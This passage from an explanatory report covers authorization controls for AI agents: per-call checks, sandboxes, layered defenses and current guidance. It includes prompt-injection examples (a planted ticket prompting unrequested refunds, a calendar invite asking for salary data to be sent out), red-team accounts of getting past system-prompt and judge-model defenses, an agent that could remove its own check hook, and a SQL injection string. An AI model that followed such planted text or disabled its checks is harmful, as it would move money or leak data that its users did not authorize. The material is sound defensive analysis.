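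This problem has no general solution. A rule can forbid a particular combination, such as purchases with address changes, but someone must first realize that the combination is revealing. Twenty kinds of record have more than a million possible combinations, and the person who receives the answer may know other facts that complete the inference. Labels help only if the policy already treats the individual records, or that combination, as sensitive. Companies can reduce the risk by giving the agent summaries instead of individual records, but enough summaries combined can still expose a person, which is why regulators control the release of statistics about individuals.

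### Permission that goes out of date

A correct authorization decision can become wrong before the call runs. For example, Dana may approve the refund on order 1182 just before a colleague refunds the same charge. Surapani and colleagues call this authorization decay. It also occurs when the task ends, the user changes the instructions, or the data involved becomes more sensitive. An expiry time only partly solves the problem, because a token can outlast its task or expire in the middle of it.

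Long-running agents are especially exposed to this because they store approvals for later use. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined how eight production agents handle stored approvals. The researchers showed that, on three of them, an attacker could exploit an approval after the circumstances that justified it had changed. Matching each new call more closely to the original approval reduced the risk but did not remove it. However, Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent rechecks tire users, who then grant broad permissions such as "remember my approval".

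*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends checking permission each time the agent accesses data, rather than once at the start of a task. A task may then fail halfway, and someone may have to undo the completed steps. The paper also cites Parakhin's analysis of what happens after a company withdraws permission. If a token remains valid for five minutes and an agent makes two calls a second, the agent could make up to 600 calls without permission. If the system rechecks permission after every ten calls, the agent can make at most ten, however fast it works.

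A check made immediately before a refund can be out of date by the time the refund is issued. Suppose the payments service gives each order a version number, and Dana's approval applies to version 7 of order 1182. The support application confirms that the order is still at version 7, but her colleague's refund changes it to version 8 before the application sends the refund Dana approved. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) concludes that the check protects a change only if both happen as one indivisible step. Here, the payments service would have to compare the version and issue the refund in the same transaction.

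*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar principle to single-use permits. The component that carries out the action has to use up the permit in the same transaction. If an outside service carries out the action, it has to redeem the permit first and recognize repeated requests. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also has the enforcement point compare the approval with the current rules when the action takes effect. An approval under last week's refund policy would fail if the company had since changed the policy.

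Version numbers cannot detect every relevant change. *Approved Too Late* (2026) studies software that continually adjusts itself to changing conditions, with a language model approving each adjustment. The software keeps changing before the approval arrives, so an action that was sensible when the model judged it may no longer be so when it runs. Version numbers would not reveal this, because nobody has withdrawn the permission or edited a record.

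When only part of a request changes, asking the user to approve everything again wastes time. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links each permission to the instructions and facts it depends on. In the paper's example, an agent books flights for two passengers, and the user moves one passenger to another date. The system cancels only the permissions that depend on the old date. If the new fare is $120 and the user's limit for that passenger was $100, the system prompts the user to raise that limit and leaves the other booking alone. A developer has to define these dependencies in advance for each kind of task.

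### Who writes the rules, and what they block

Someone has to write the policies for all of these systems. Suresh and Gao wrote one for each area of AgentDojo, covering every tool, its permitted purposes and its protected arguments. They used the descriptions of the benchmark's user tasks but did not change the policies after the tests began. A company would have less information because it does not know what its staff will ask next month. Rules can also conflict without their writers noticing. An automatic analysis of Suresh and Gao's sample policy for customer service found that two rules together made it impossible for any agent to obtain permission to delete a customer.

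ActGov relies on a model for much of the rule-writing. For the main tests, GPT-5.5 drafted rules from the tools' specifications, ordinary tasks and records of earlier attacks. The program Z3 then searched for situations where the rules would violate a stated safety requirement. The model revised the rules over ten rounds with human review, and the researchers froze them before testing.

When the agent later proposes a call, a fixed program applies the rules, but a model supplies some of the facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Z3 can prove that the rules satisfy the stated requirements, but not that the requirements are complete or that the model's facts are correct. If the model wrongly labeled order 2207 as coming from Dana's message, the program could apply every rule correctly and still approve call 3.

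In Zhang and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, ActGov reduced the attack success rate from between 3% and 7% to zero with all four models. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that DeepSeek-v4-pro completed from 87.8% to 75.5%. On AgentDyn, ActGov reduced the same model's completion rate for ordinary tasks from 76.7% to 60.0% and the attack success rate from 8.6% to 0.7%.

Rules written for one set of tasks worked badly on another. With the AgentDojo rules applied to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of ordinary tasks. Rules drafted by three different models, without human review, allowed the agent to complete between 28% and 53% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded with any of them. In these tests, poor rules mostly blocked legitimate work and seldom let attacks through. Dana would probably notice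 such errors quickly, but she might then ask for the rules to be relaxed.

All of these results come from benchmarks with simulated tools, and Zhu and Wang's tasks and data are entirely synthetic. The studies did not measure how attackers would adapt over months or how carefully staff would review held calls.

None of the studies compares its system with the narrowest ordinary credential a company could issue. Suresh and Gao come closest. In one controlled scenario, they compared AgentCap with credentials that limited the time and number of calls but not the resource or the arguments. AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls, while the limited credentials allowed eight calls of any kind before they ran out.

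A stronger competitor to these systems would be a token for one refund of $40 on order 1182, issued through Rich Authorization Requests with the details from Dana's own message. It would stop calls 2, 3 and 4 without them, provided the payments service enforced the details and the agent held no other credentials. The systems probably offer more when Dana's message does not identify the order, or when calls that are each acceptable cause harm in combination.

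## Where the check is placed and how the layers divide the work

A rule about refunds applies only to requests that reach the component enforcing it. Suppose the support application checks every call the model makes, but an old reporting script also holds a key to the payments service. Anyone who can run the script can issue refunds without going through the application's checks. Firewalls, role checks and intent certificates have the same limitation. Dana's employer therefore has to decide where to put a check as well as which rules it should apply.

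### Six positions for an enforcement point

Surapani and colleagues compare six positions for the component that intercepts a tool call. For each position, the table lists the information available, the main weakness, and what would happen to call 3, the $90 refund on order 2207 that Dana did not request.

| Position | Information available | Result for call 3 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool's name, schema and arguments | Denied, if the check also receives Dana's message | Calls that take another path avoid it |
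| In the agent's runtime (here, the support application) | The task, its steps, any sub-agents and the source of each argument | Denied, because the order number came from a ticket | Tied to one agent framework |
| Around the tool | The tool and its arguments | Allowed, because $90 is under the cap | No information about the tool's hidden side effects |
| At a gateway in front of the tools | The address, the object and the token's contents | Allowed, unless the token specifies the order | May lack the task |
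| At the sandbox boundary | Files, processes and network addresses | Allowed, because the payments service is an approved address | Cannot interpret requests to applications |
| In the receiving service | The operation, the record and the credential | Allowed, if the billing records show a $90 duplicate charge | Often receives only the agent's credential |

A check near the model has access to more information about the task, including Dana's message, but a check near the payments service is harder to bypass because every refund goes through that service.

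A company can ease this trade-off in two ways. The support application can pass on the details of Dana's request, for example in a token that specifies the order and the amount. The company can also give only the gateway a credential for the payments service, so that a script that skips the gateway can't authenticate. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, a page of guidance for AWS customers, describes a gateway that manages a separate credential for each tool. Even with such a gateway, the company would have to find the old reporting script and cancel its key.

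Surapani and colleagues recommend combining checks at several positions. The runtime would remove tools the task does not need, a wrapper around each tool would validate the arguments, the gateway would apply rules about resources, the sandbox would limit effects on the machine, and the receiving service would confirm the final operation. An agent with a few fixed tools would probably get most of the benefit from checks in the support application, which has Dana's message, and the payments service, which every refund must pass through.

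### One denied call, step by step

To show how much the check's position matters, Surapani and colleagues trace an invented example from the user's instruction to the log entry. In it, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings.

1. The system gives the agent permission to read that week's calendar, but not to write or send anything.
2. The agent requests the list of meetings, and the enforcement point allows the call.
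3. The calendar returns the invitations. One contains a sentence asking for the user's salary information to go to an outside address. The system labels the text of the invitations as untrusted.
4. The agent tries to look up the salary in the personnel system. The enforcement point denies the call because that system is outside the task and the request came from untrusted text.
5. The agent tries to email the outside address. The enforcement point denies this too, because the task does not include sending and untrusted text may not lead to a sensitive action.
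6. The enforcement point records the call, the rule that matched and the sources that influenced the request. Each record includes a cryptographic summary of the one before it, so later changes are detectable.
7. The user reviews the denial and can allow the call once, narrow it or confirm the refusal.

Neither denial depends on recognizing the sentence in the invitation as an attack. Checks in other places would handle the email differently. A wrapper around the email tool could refuse all outside recipients, but it could not distinguish this message from one the user wanted. A gateway at the mail service would receive a valid token and an outside address, so it would have to block every outside email or let this one through. The decision in step 5 requires a check in the runtime that has a record of where the text came from. If a sub-agent called the mail service directly, only a check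 in the service could stop the call.

The example is easy because a summary of meetings requires no email. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to a client, sending would be part of the task, and the system would have to verify the recipient and check that the message contained nothing from the personnel system. The trace is also invented, so it provides no evidence of how reliably a real system would label the text.

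### Sandboxes and code that a tool starts

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. In some sandboxes, the operating system blocks forbidden requests from any program inside. Others run the agent in a virtual machine with its own kernel, the core of the operating system.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats three controls as mandatory, mainly for coding agents:

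- Block network connections except to known-good addresses, so that an attacker cannot upload stolen files or open a remote connection to the machine.
- Block writing outside the agent's working folder, because some files elsewhere run automatically, such as the one that starts with each command-line session.
- Block writing to the agent's configuration files wherever they are, because these can define commands that run outside the sandbox.

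NVIDIA argues that checks on tool calls are insufficient for agents that run code. Suppose a coding agent is allowed to run a project's tests. A per-call check receives the command `pytest`, finds it on the list of permitted commands and allows it. If a planted instruction has led the agent to add malicious code to one of the tests, that test can now read the developer's keys and try to upload them. The check covers only the command that starts the tests, while a sandbox covers every process inside it, however that process started.

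NVIDIA's later article *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports similar weaknesses. The company's security testers spent six months attacking various agents, and sometimes took control of the machine just by asking the agent to write and run a script or install a package. Reviewing commands with a second model helped little, because coding agents routinely install packages. Restricting network connections slowed the testers down by forcing them to work through the agent itself, but it did not always protect secrets, because they could often persuade the agent to print its credentials in the chat. The article gives no counts, so it does not show how common these weaknesses are.

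Sandboxes do not enforce spending limits or lists of approved recipients, as Uchibeke argues, so they cannot distinguish call 1 from call 3. Call 3 is manipulated output, a risk that NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance explicitly excludes as the user's responsibility.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of tool. If a tool runs code, it is hard to predict from the arguments what will happen, so the sandbox has to limit the damage. If a tool sends a request to a service, a rule can check the order and the amount in the arguments. Uchibeke accepts that his system does not stop attacks on the operating system's kernel. NVIDIA's reference design, as described in *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories*, supplements sandboxes by requiring a person to approve every action that changes something.

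Per-call authorization may depend on a sandbox, because an agent could otherwise edit its configuration to remove the hook that runs the check. NVIDIA's third mandatory control prevents such edits. But NVIDIA warns that hooks often run outside the sandbox, and that many sandboxes share the host machine's kernel, which leaves the kernel open to attack from inside the sandbox.

Dana's agent has no tool for running commands, so its sandbox mainly restricts which network addresses it can reach. That would change if a developer gave it a general scripting tool to produce monthly reports. NVIDIA's testers recommend avoiding such tools wherever possible.

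### The whole stack

The table compares the layers at the support desk, including the payments service's own checks against its billing records.

| Layer | Information it uses | When it decides | Who maintains it | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAF | The content and origin of web requests | When a request reaches the site | Security team | Known attacks, such as SQL injection | Well-formed requests that nobody wanted |
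| IAM | Accounts, logins and tokens | At login and when it issues a token | IT department | Former employees and unknown programs | Harmful calls during a valid session |
| RBAC | The requester's role and the type of operation | On each request to a service | Administrators and service owners | Operations outside the job | The wrong order, amount or recipient within the job |
| Sandbox | Files, processes and network addresses | Whenever a program tries to use one | Platform team | Access to private files and uploads to unknown addresses | Harmful requests to approved services |
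| Per-call authorization | The tool, arguments, user, task and earlier calls | Before each tool call | The agent's developers and data owners | Calls outside the task or its limits | Calls that avoid it, and harm within the task |
| Payments service | The amount and the billing records | When it processes a refund | Payments team | Refunds that the company does not owe | Whether Dana asked for the refund |

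Suppose the company has all six layers. The per-call rules permit only what Dana's message requests, which is to read today's tickets and refund $40 on order 1182. Order 2207 has a genuine duplicate charge of $90. The company must also handle two problems besides the four calls. A visitor to the public order page types `1 OR 1=1--` to get every customer's order, and an employee dismissed last week tries to log in. Each cell in the table gives the decision the layer would make on its own, and a dash means the request does not pass through that layer.

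| Request | WAF | IAM | RBAC | Sandbox | Per-call | Payments service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund $40 on order 1182 | – | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 2. Refund $400 on order 2207 | – | Allow | Allow | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| 3. Refund $90 on order 2207 | – | Allow | Allow | Allow | Deny | Allow |
| 4. Email the customer list | – | Allow | Allow | Allow | Deny | – |
| Database attack | Deny | – | Allow | – | – | – |
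| Dismissed employee's login | Allow | Deny | – | – | – | – |

The WAF stops the database attack because the string scores above its threshold. The role check does not help, since the order page's own database account needs permission to read orders. Per-call authorization never receives the request because no agent is involved. The dismissed employee fills in the login form normally, so the WAF lets the form through, but the login fails because the IT department has disabled the account.

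If the IT department had forgotten to disable the account, per-call authorization would not have made up for the mistake. The former employee could have logged in and asked the agent to refund a friend's order. The agent's call would have been allowed because it exactly matched the request, and rules based on the user's message are only reliable if the right person wrote it.

Call 2 fails at more than one layer, but each of the other harmful requests fails at only one, so six layers do not give sixfold protection. The examples somewhat understate the overlap between layers, because each one illustrates the gap that a particular layer fills. The company could add some overlap with little work. For example, the mail service could refuse attachments that contain more than one customer's records, which would give the company a second way to stop call 4 if the list were attached.

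### How the layers combine

A call runs only if every layer on its path allows it. If A₁ to Aₙ are the sets of calls that the n layers on a path allow, the calls that get through are:

> A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Kuhn's proposal to treat a role as an upper limit and the combined owner and agent policies in Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement both work this way. Adding per-call authorization to a path can only reduce the set of calls that get through. If Dana's refund limit is $500, the payments service still refuses a $600 refund even when a per-call rule permits it.

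This guarantee holds only if the other layers keep making their own decisions. Suppose the gateway connects to the payments service with a powerful credential of its own, and the service accepts any refund that arrives with it. The service no longer applies Dana's limit, so a faulty gateway rule that permits $600 now results in a $600 refund, and the gateway has become a confused deputy. To avoid this, the gateway has to pass on the user's identity, and the payments service has to keep checking that user's limit. AWS lists not passing on the identity as a common mistake, because every call then runs with the agent's permissions.

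With several paths to the same service, the company has to combine the results differently. If B₁ is the set of refunds that get through the support application and B₂ is the set that the old reporting script can make, the refunds that can happen are:

> B₁ ∪ B₂

Tightening the rules in the support application shrinks B₁ but leaves B₂ unchanged. A company may therefore gain more by removing one forgotten key than by adding more checks to the agent's normal path.

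Because a call must pass every layer, wrong refusals also add up. If five layers each wrongly refuse 1% of legitimate calls, independently of one another, together they refuse about 5%. A task that needs 20 calls then has a 63% chance of at least one wrong refusal. Real layers differ in their error rates, but a long task still needs a much lower rate of wrong refusals per call than a single request does to finish as reliably.

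### When layers fail together

Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss 5% of harmful calls independently, both miss only one harmful call in 400. But if both read a person's refund limit from the same directory, and an error there makes them both allow the same 1% of harmful calls, at least one in 100 gets through, however good the checks are otherwise.

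The identity provider is the most obvious shared dependency. The per-call rules that AWS describes can test the user's role, scopes and identity, which all come from a token issued by the identity provider. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account there could raise a trainee's limit to $500, and the login, the role check and the per-call rule would all accept the change. The payments service's records would still show which charges were duplicates, because those records don't come from the identity provider. If an outage stops the identity provider from issuing tokens and every layer refuses calls it cannot verify, the support desk cannot make any refunds.

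A gateway can also concentrate several controls in one place. AWS's gateway verifies tokens, applies policies, limits the rate of requests and supplies much of the log, so a call that bypasses it avoids all of these. The company could also leave the policy engine in log-only mode after a trial, and the engine would then log denials without blocking any calls. In the Capital One breach, too, the attacker used a firewall's role to reach the data.

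Layers can also enforce the same wrong policy. If the payments team writes a $1,000 limit in its refund policy when it means $100, and the developers copy that figure into the role, the per-call rule and the payments service, all three will work correctly and allow a $900 refund. Another layer that used the same figure would allow it too, but a second person who calculated the limit from past refunds might notice the error.

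Combining two models that read the same text is also a weak defense. NVIDIA's testers often found systems protected by a system prompt that forbade risky behavior, sometimes with a second model judging the inputs or outputs. They got past these defenses on several systems by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging a problem, or by building up to the forbidden request over several messages. They therefore recommend enforcing controls outside the model's reach, though they also advise using recent models as judges because these are harder to manipulate.

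### Delay and maintenance

According to Surapani and colleagues, a firewall or database permission check takes microseconds, while evaluating the task, the chain of delegation and the source of each argument may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. An agent may make hundreds of calls in a session. At Uchibeke's measured median of 53 milliseconds, 200 calls would add about 11 seconds, not counting network time. That delay would hardly matter for an overnight report, but Dana might notice it while a customer waits.

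Developers can reduce the delay by skipping checks on minor calls, reusing earlier decisions or checking calls in batches, but attackers can exploit each of these shortcuts. Surapani and colleagues suggest a fast path for calls that are clearly safe and a full evaluation for the rest. The component that sorts the calls would then become a target. An attacker could also plant text that provokes many borderline calls and overloads the full evaluation, delaying legitimate refunds.

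Most of the delay a sandbox adds comes at startup. Uchibeke puts this at about 150 milliseconds for E2B, a service that runs agents' code in small virtual machines. NVIDIA says the overhead of virtualization is often modest compared with the time the model takes. Waiting for a person to approve a call takes much longer than either. AWS recommends setting a deadline for each approval and passing the request to someone else if nobody responds, so that a refund does not wait indefinitely when the approver is unavailable.

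Maintenance is probably a bigger burden than delay. The WAF needs exclusions for false alarms, the directory needs access reviews, and the sandbox needs a current list of addresses and files. Per-call authorization also needs a description of every tool, rules about its arguments and a way to derive limits from requests. AWS recommends reviewing the permissions every quarter and setting an alarm for sudden increases in denials. Such an increase could come from an attack, but it could just as well occur because someone changed a tool without updating the rules.

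Surapani and colleagues note that tool operators would bear much of the burden of verifying who delegated what, while the companies that deploy agents would benefit from the better records. They compare this with the slow adoption of email authentication. Developers may also avoid the official path if it takes too much effort, which creates more paths like the old reporting script.

NVIDIA proposes four tiers of rules to limit the number of approvals. The company using the agent blocks access to its most sensitive files, and nobody can override the block. The agent may freely read and write in its working folder, except for configuration files. The company can permit specific exceptions, such as reading one particular key. A person must approve every other action each time, because an attacker could later exploit a stored approval.

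### Three designs that companies can compare

Surapani and colleagues assess three designs against seven requirements they derived from the literature. The first is an MCP server with OAuth 2.1, a draft revision of the OAuth framework, inside one organization. The second is Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service for building agents. In the third, an agent in one organization hands part of a task to an agent in another through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents. They found no documented system of this kind, so they assembled the third design from protocol descriptions.

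| Requirement | MCP with OAuth 2.1 | Bedrock Agents | Two organizations with A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call traces to a verified chain of principals | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Delegation is explicit and limited | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Authority narrows at each step | None | None | None |
| The task limits what combined information can reveal | None | None | None |
| Permission expires and can end with the task | Substantial | Substantial | None |
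| An independent component checks every call | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Records resist tampering and identify a person | Partial | Substantial | None |

The ratings come from documentation, not from tests or incident data, and some are generous. Bedrock Agents gets "substantial" for traceability because every call traces to the agent's role, but the calls don't identify the person behind the request. MCP with OAuth gets the same rating for checking every call, although the review says elsewhere that MCP's authorization rules do not address this requirement.

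The failures share a cause that is easier to verify. In all three designs, the components pass each other a credential but no description of the task. For example, when one Bedrock agent calls another, it uses its own role's permissions, not a narrower version of what the user delegated. The receiving agent therefore cannot tell whether the work is still within the original request.

Surapani and colleagues conclude that the best available arrangement combines MCP's scopes, a cloud platform's identities and logs, and an independent check on each call that considers arguments and earlier steps. They say none of the three designs includes such a check. AWS sells one as Policy in AgentCore, but AgentCore is a different product from Bedrock Agents.

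For a smaller deployment, in which one organization runs one agent with a fixed set of tools and no sub-agents, they consider verified identity and a check on every call essential, and records nearly as important. The other requirements can be added as the system grows. The support desk fits this description, but its planted ticket shows that limits on delegation may be more urgent than they suggest. A verified agent whose calls are all checked can still issue the wrong refund if nobody has stated what Dana delegated.

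### What current guidance recommends and what the law requires

NIST has begun to address authorization for agents but has not yet published detailed instructions. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) sought public comment on how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The proposed project includes tracking the sources of prompts and data, which most requests to a payments service lack, so that policies can take them into account. For now, the project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

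NIST followed this on October 27 with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a blog post that sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they include minimal, temporary and revocable access, human involvement when the stakes rise, and a record that the agent cannot alter. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. In NIST's view, preventing a confused deputy requires a combination of explicit delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. NIST acknowledges that standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle, and a practice guide is still to come.

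NIST is also planning to adapt SP 800-53, its catalog of security controls, to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists single agents and groups of agents among the proposed uses, but the only outline on offer covers predictive AI. (A September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", hence the title.)

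OWASP, which maintains the Core Rule Set, also publishes a list of the ten main risks for agents. Polygraf AI's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* dates the list to December 9, 2025. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarizes the second risk as agents misusing legitimate tools, which describes call 3 well. Auth0 concludes from the first two risks that agents need "Intent Gates", a further check before they move money, delete records or change system settings. All three companies sell security products, and the list is not evidence that any particular product reduces these risks.

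AWS gives the most specific instructions. It recommends an external, deterministic check before every tool runs, regardless of how the agent decided to call it, and rates the risk of going without one as high. It considers prompt instructions insufficient for this purpose. It also recommends that a person review operations that change something, such as sending emails or making financial transactions. Since Policy in AgentCore has no documented way to hold a call for approval, AWS directs developers to its Step Functions service, which can pause a process until someone responds.

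Taken literally, this advice would require Dana to approve the $40 refund she has just requested. The company could reasonably treat her message as approval when the refund's order and amount match it exactly, and ask her only about other refunds. AWS does not suggest this exception, but it would let her focus on calls like the $90 refund.

This guidance is voluntary for a private company. The EU AI Act is binding, but the relevant duties cover only high-risk systems. Their providers will have to record events automatically, keep the logs, and let people monitor, intervene in and interrupt the system's operation. Surapani and colleagues stress that even an agent in a sensitive field such as employment or healthcare may not count as high-risk. For example, the Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks unless the system profiles people. An agent that refunds duplicate charges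 for a retailer is probably not high-risk.

Other rules may apply to the data an agent handles. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a legal basis for processing personal data and the ability to identify breaches, so call 4 could create legal obligations for Dana's employer. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, both require audit records. Surapani and colleagues point out that these rules were written for single applications and transactions, while an agent's work may leave traces in several systems.

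None of these rules requires per-call authorization. The EU AI Act requires results, such as traceability and human oversight, but leaves the design to the provider. For a high-risk system, a complete log entry for a call like call 3 could help meet the Act's record-keeping duty even if the refund went through.
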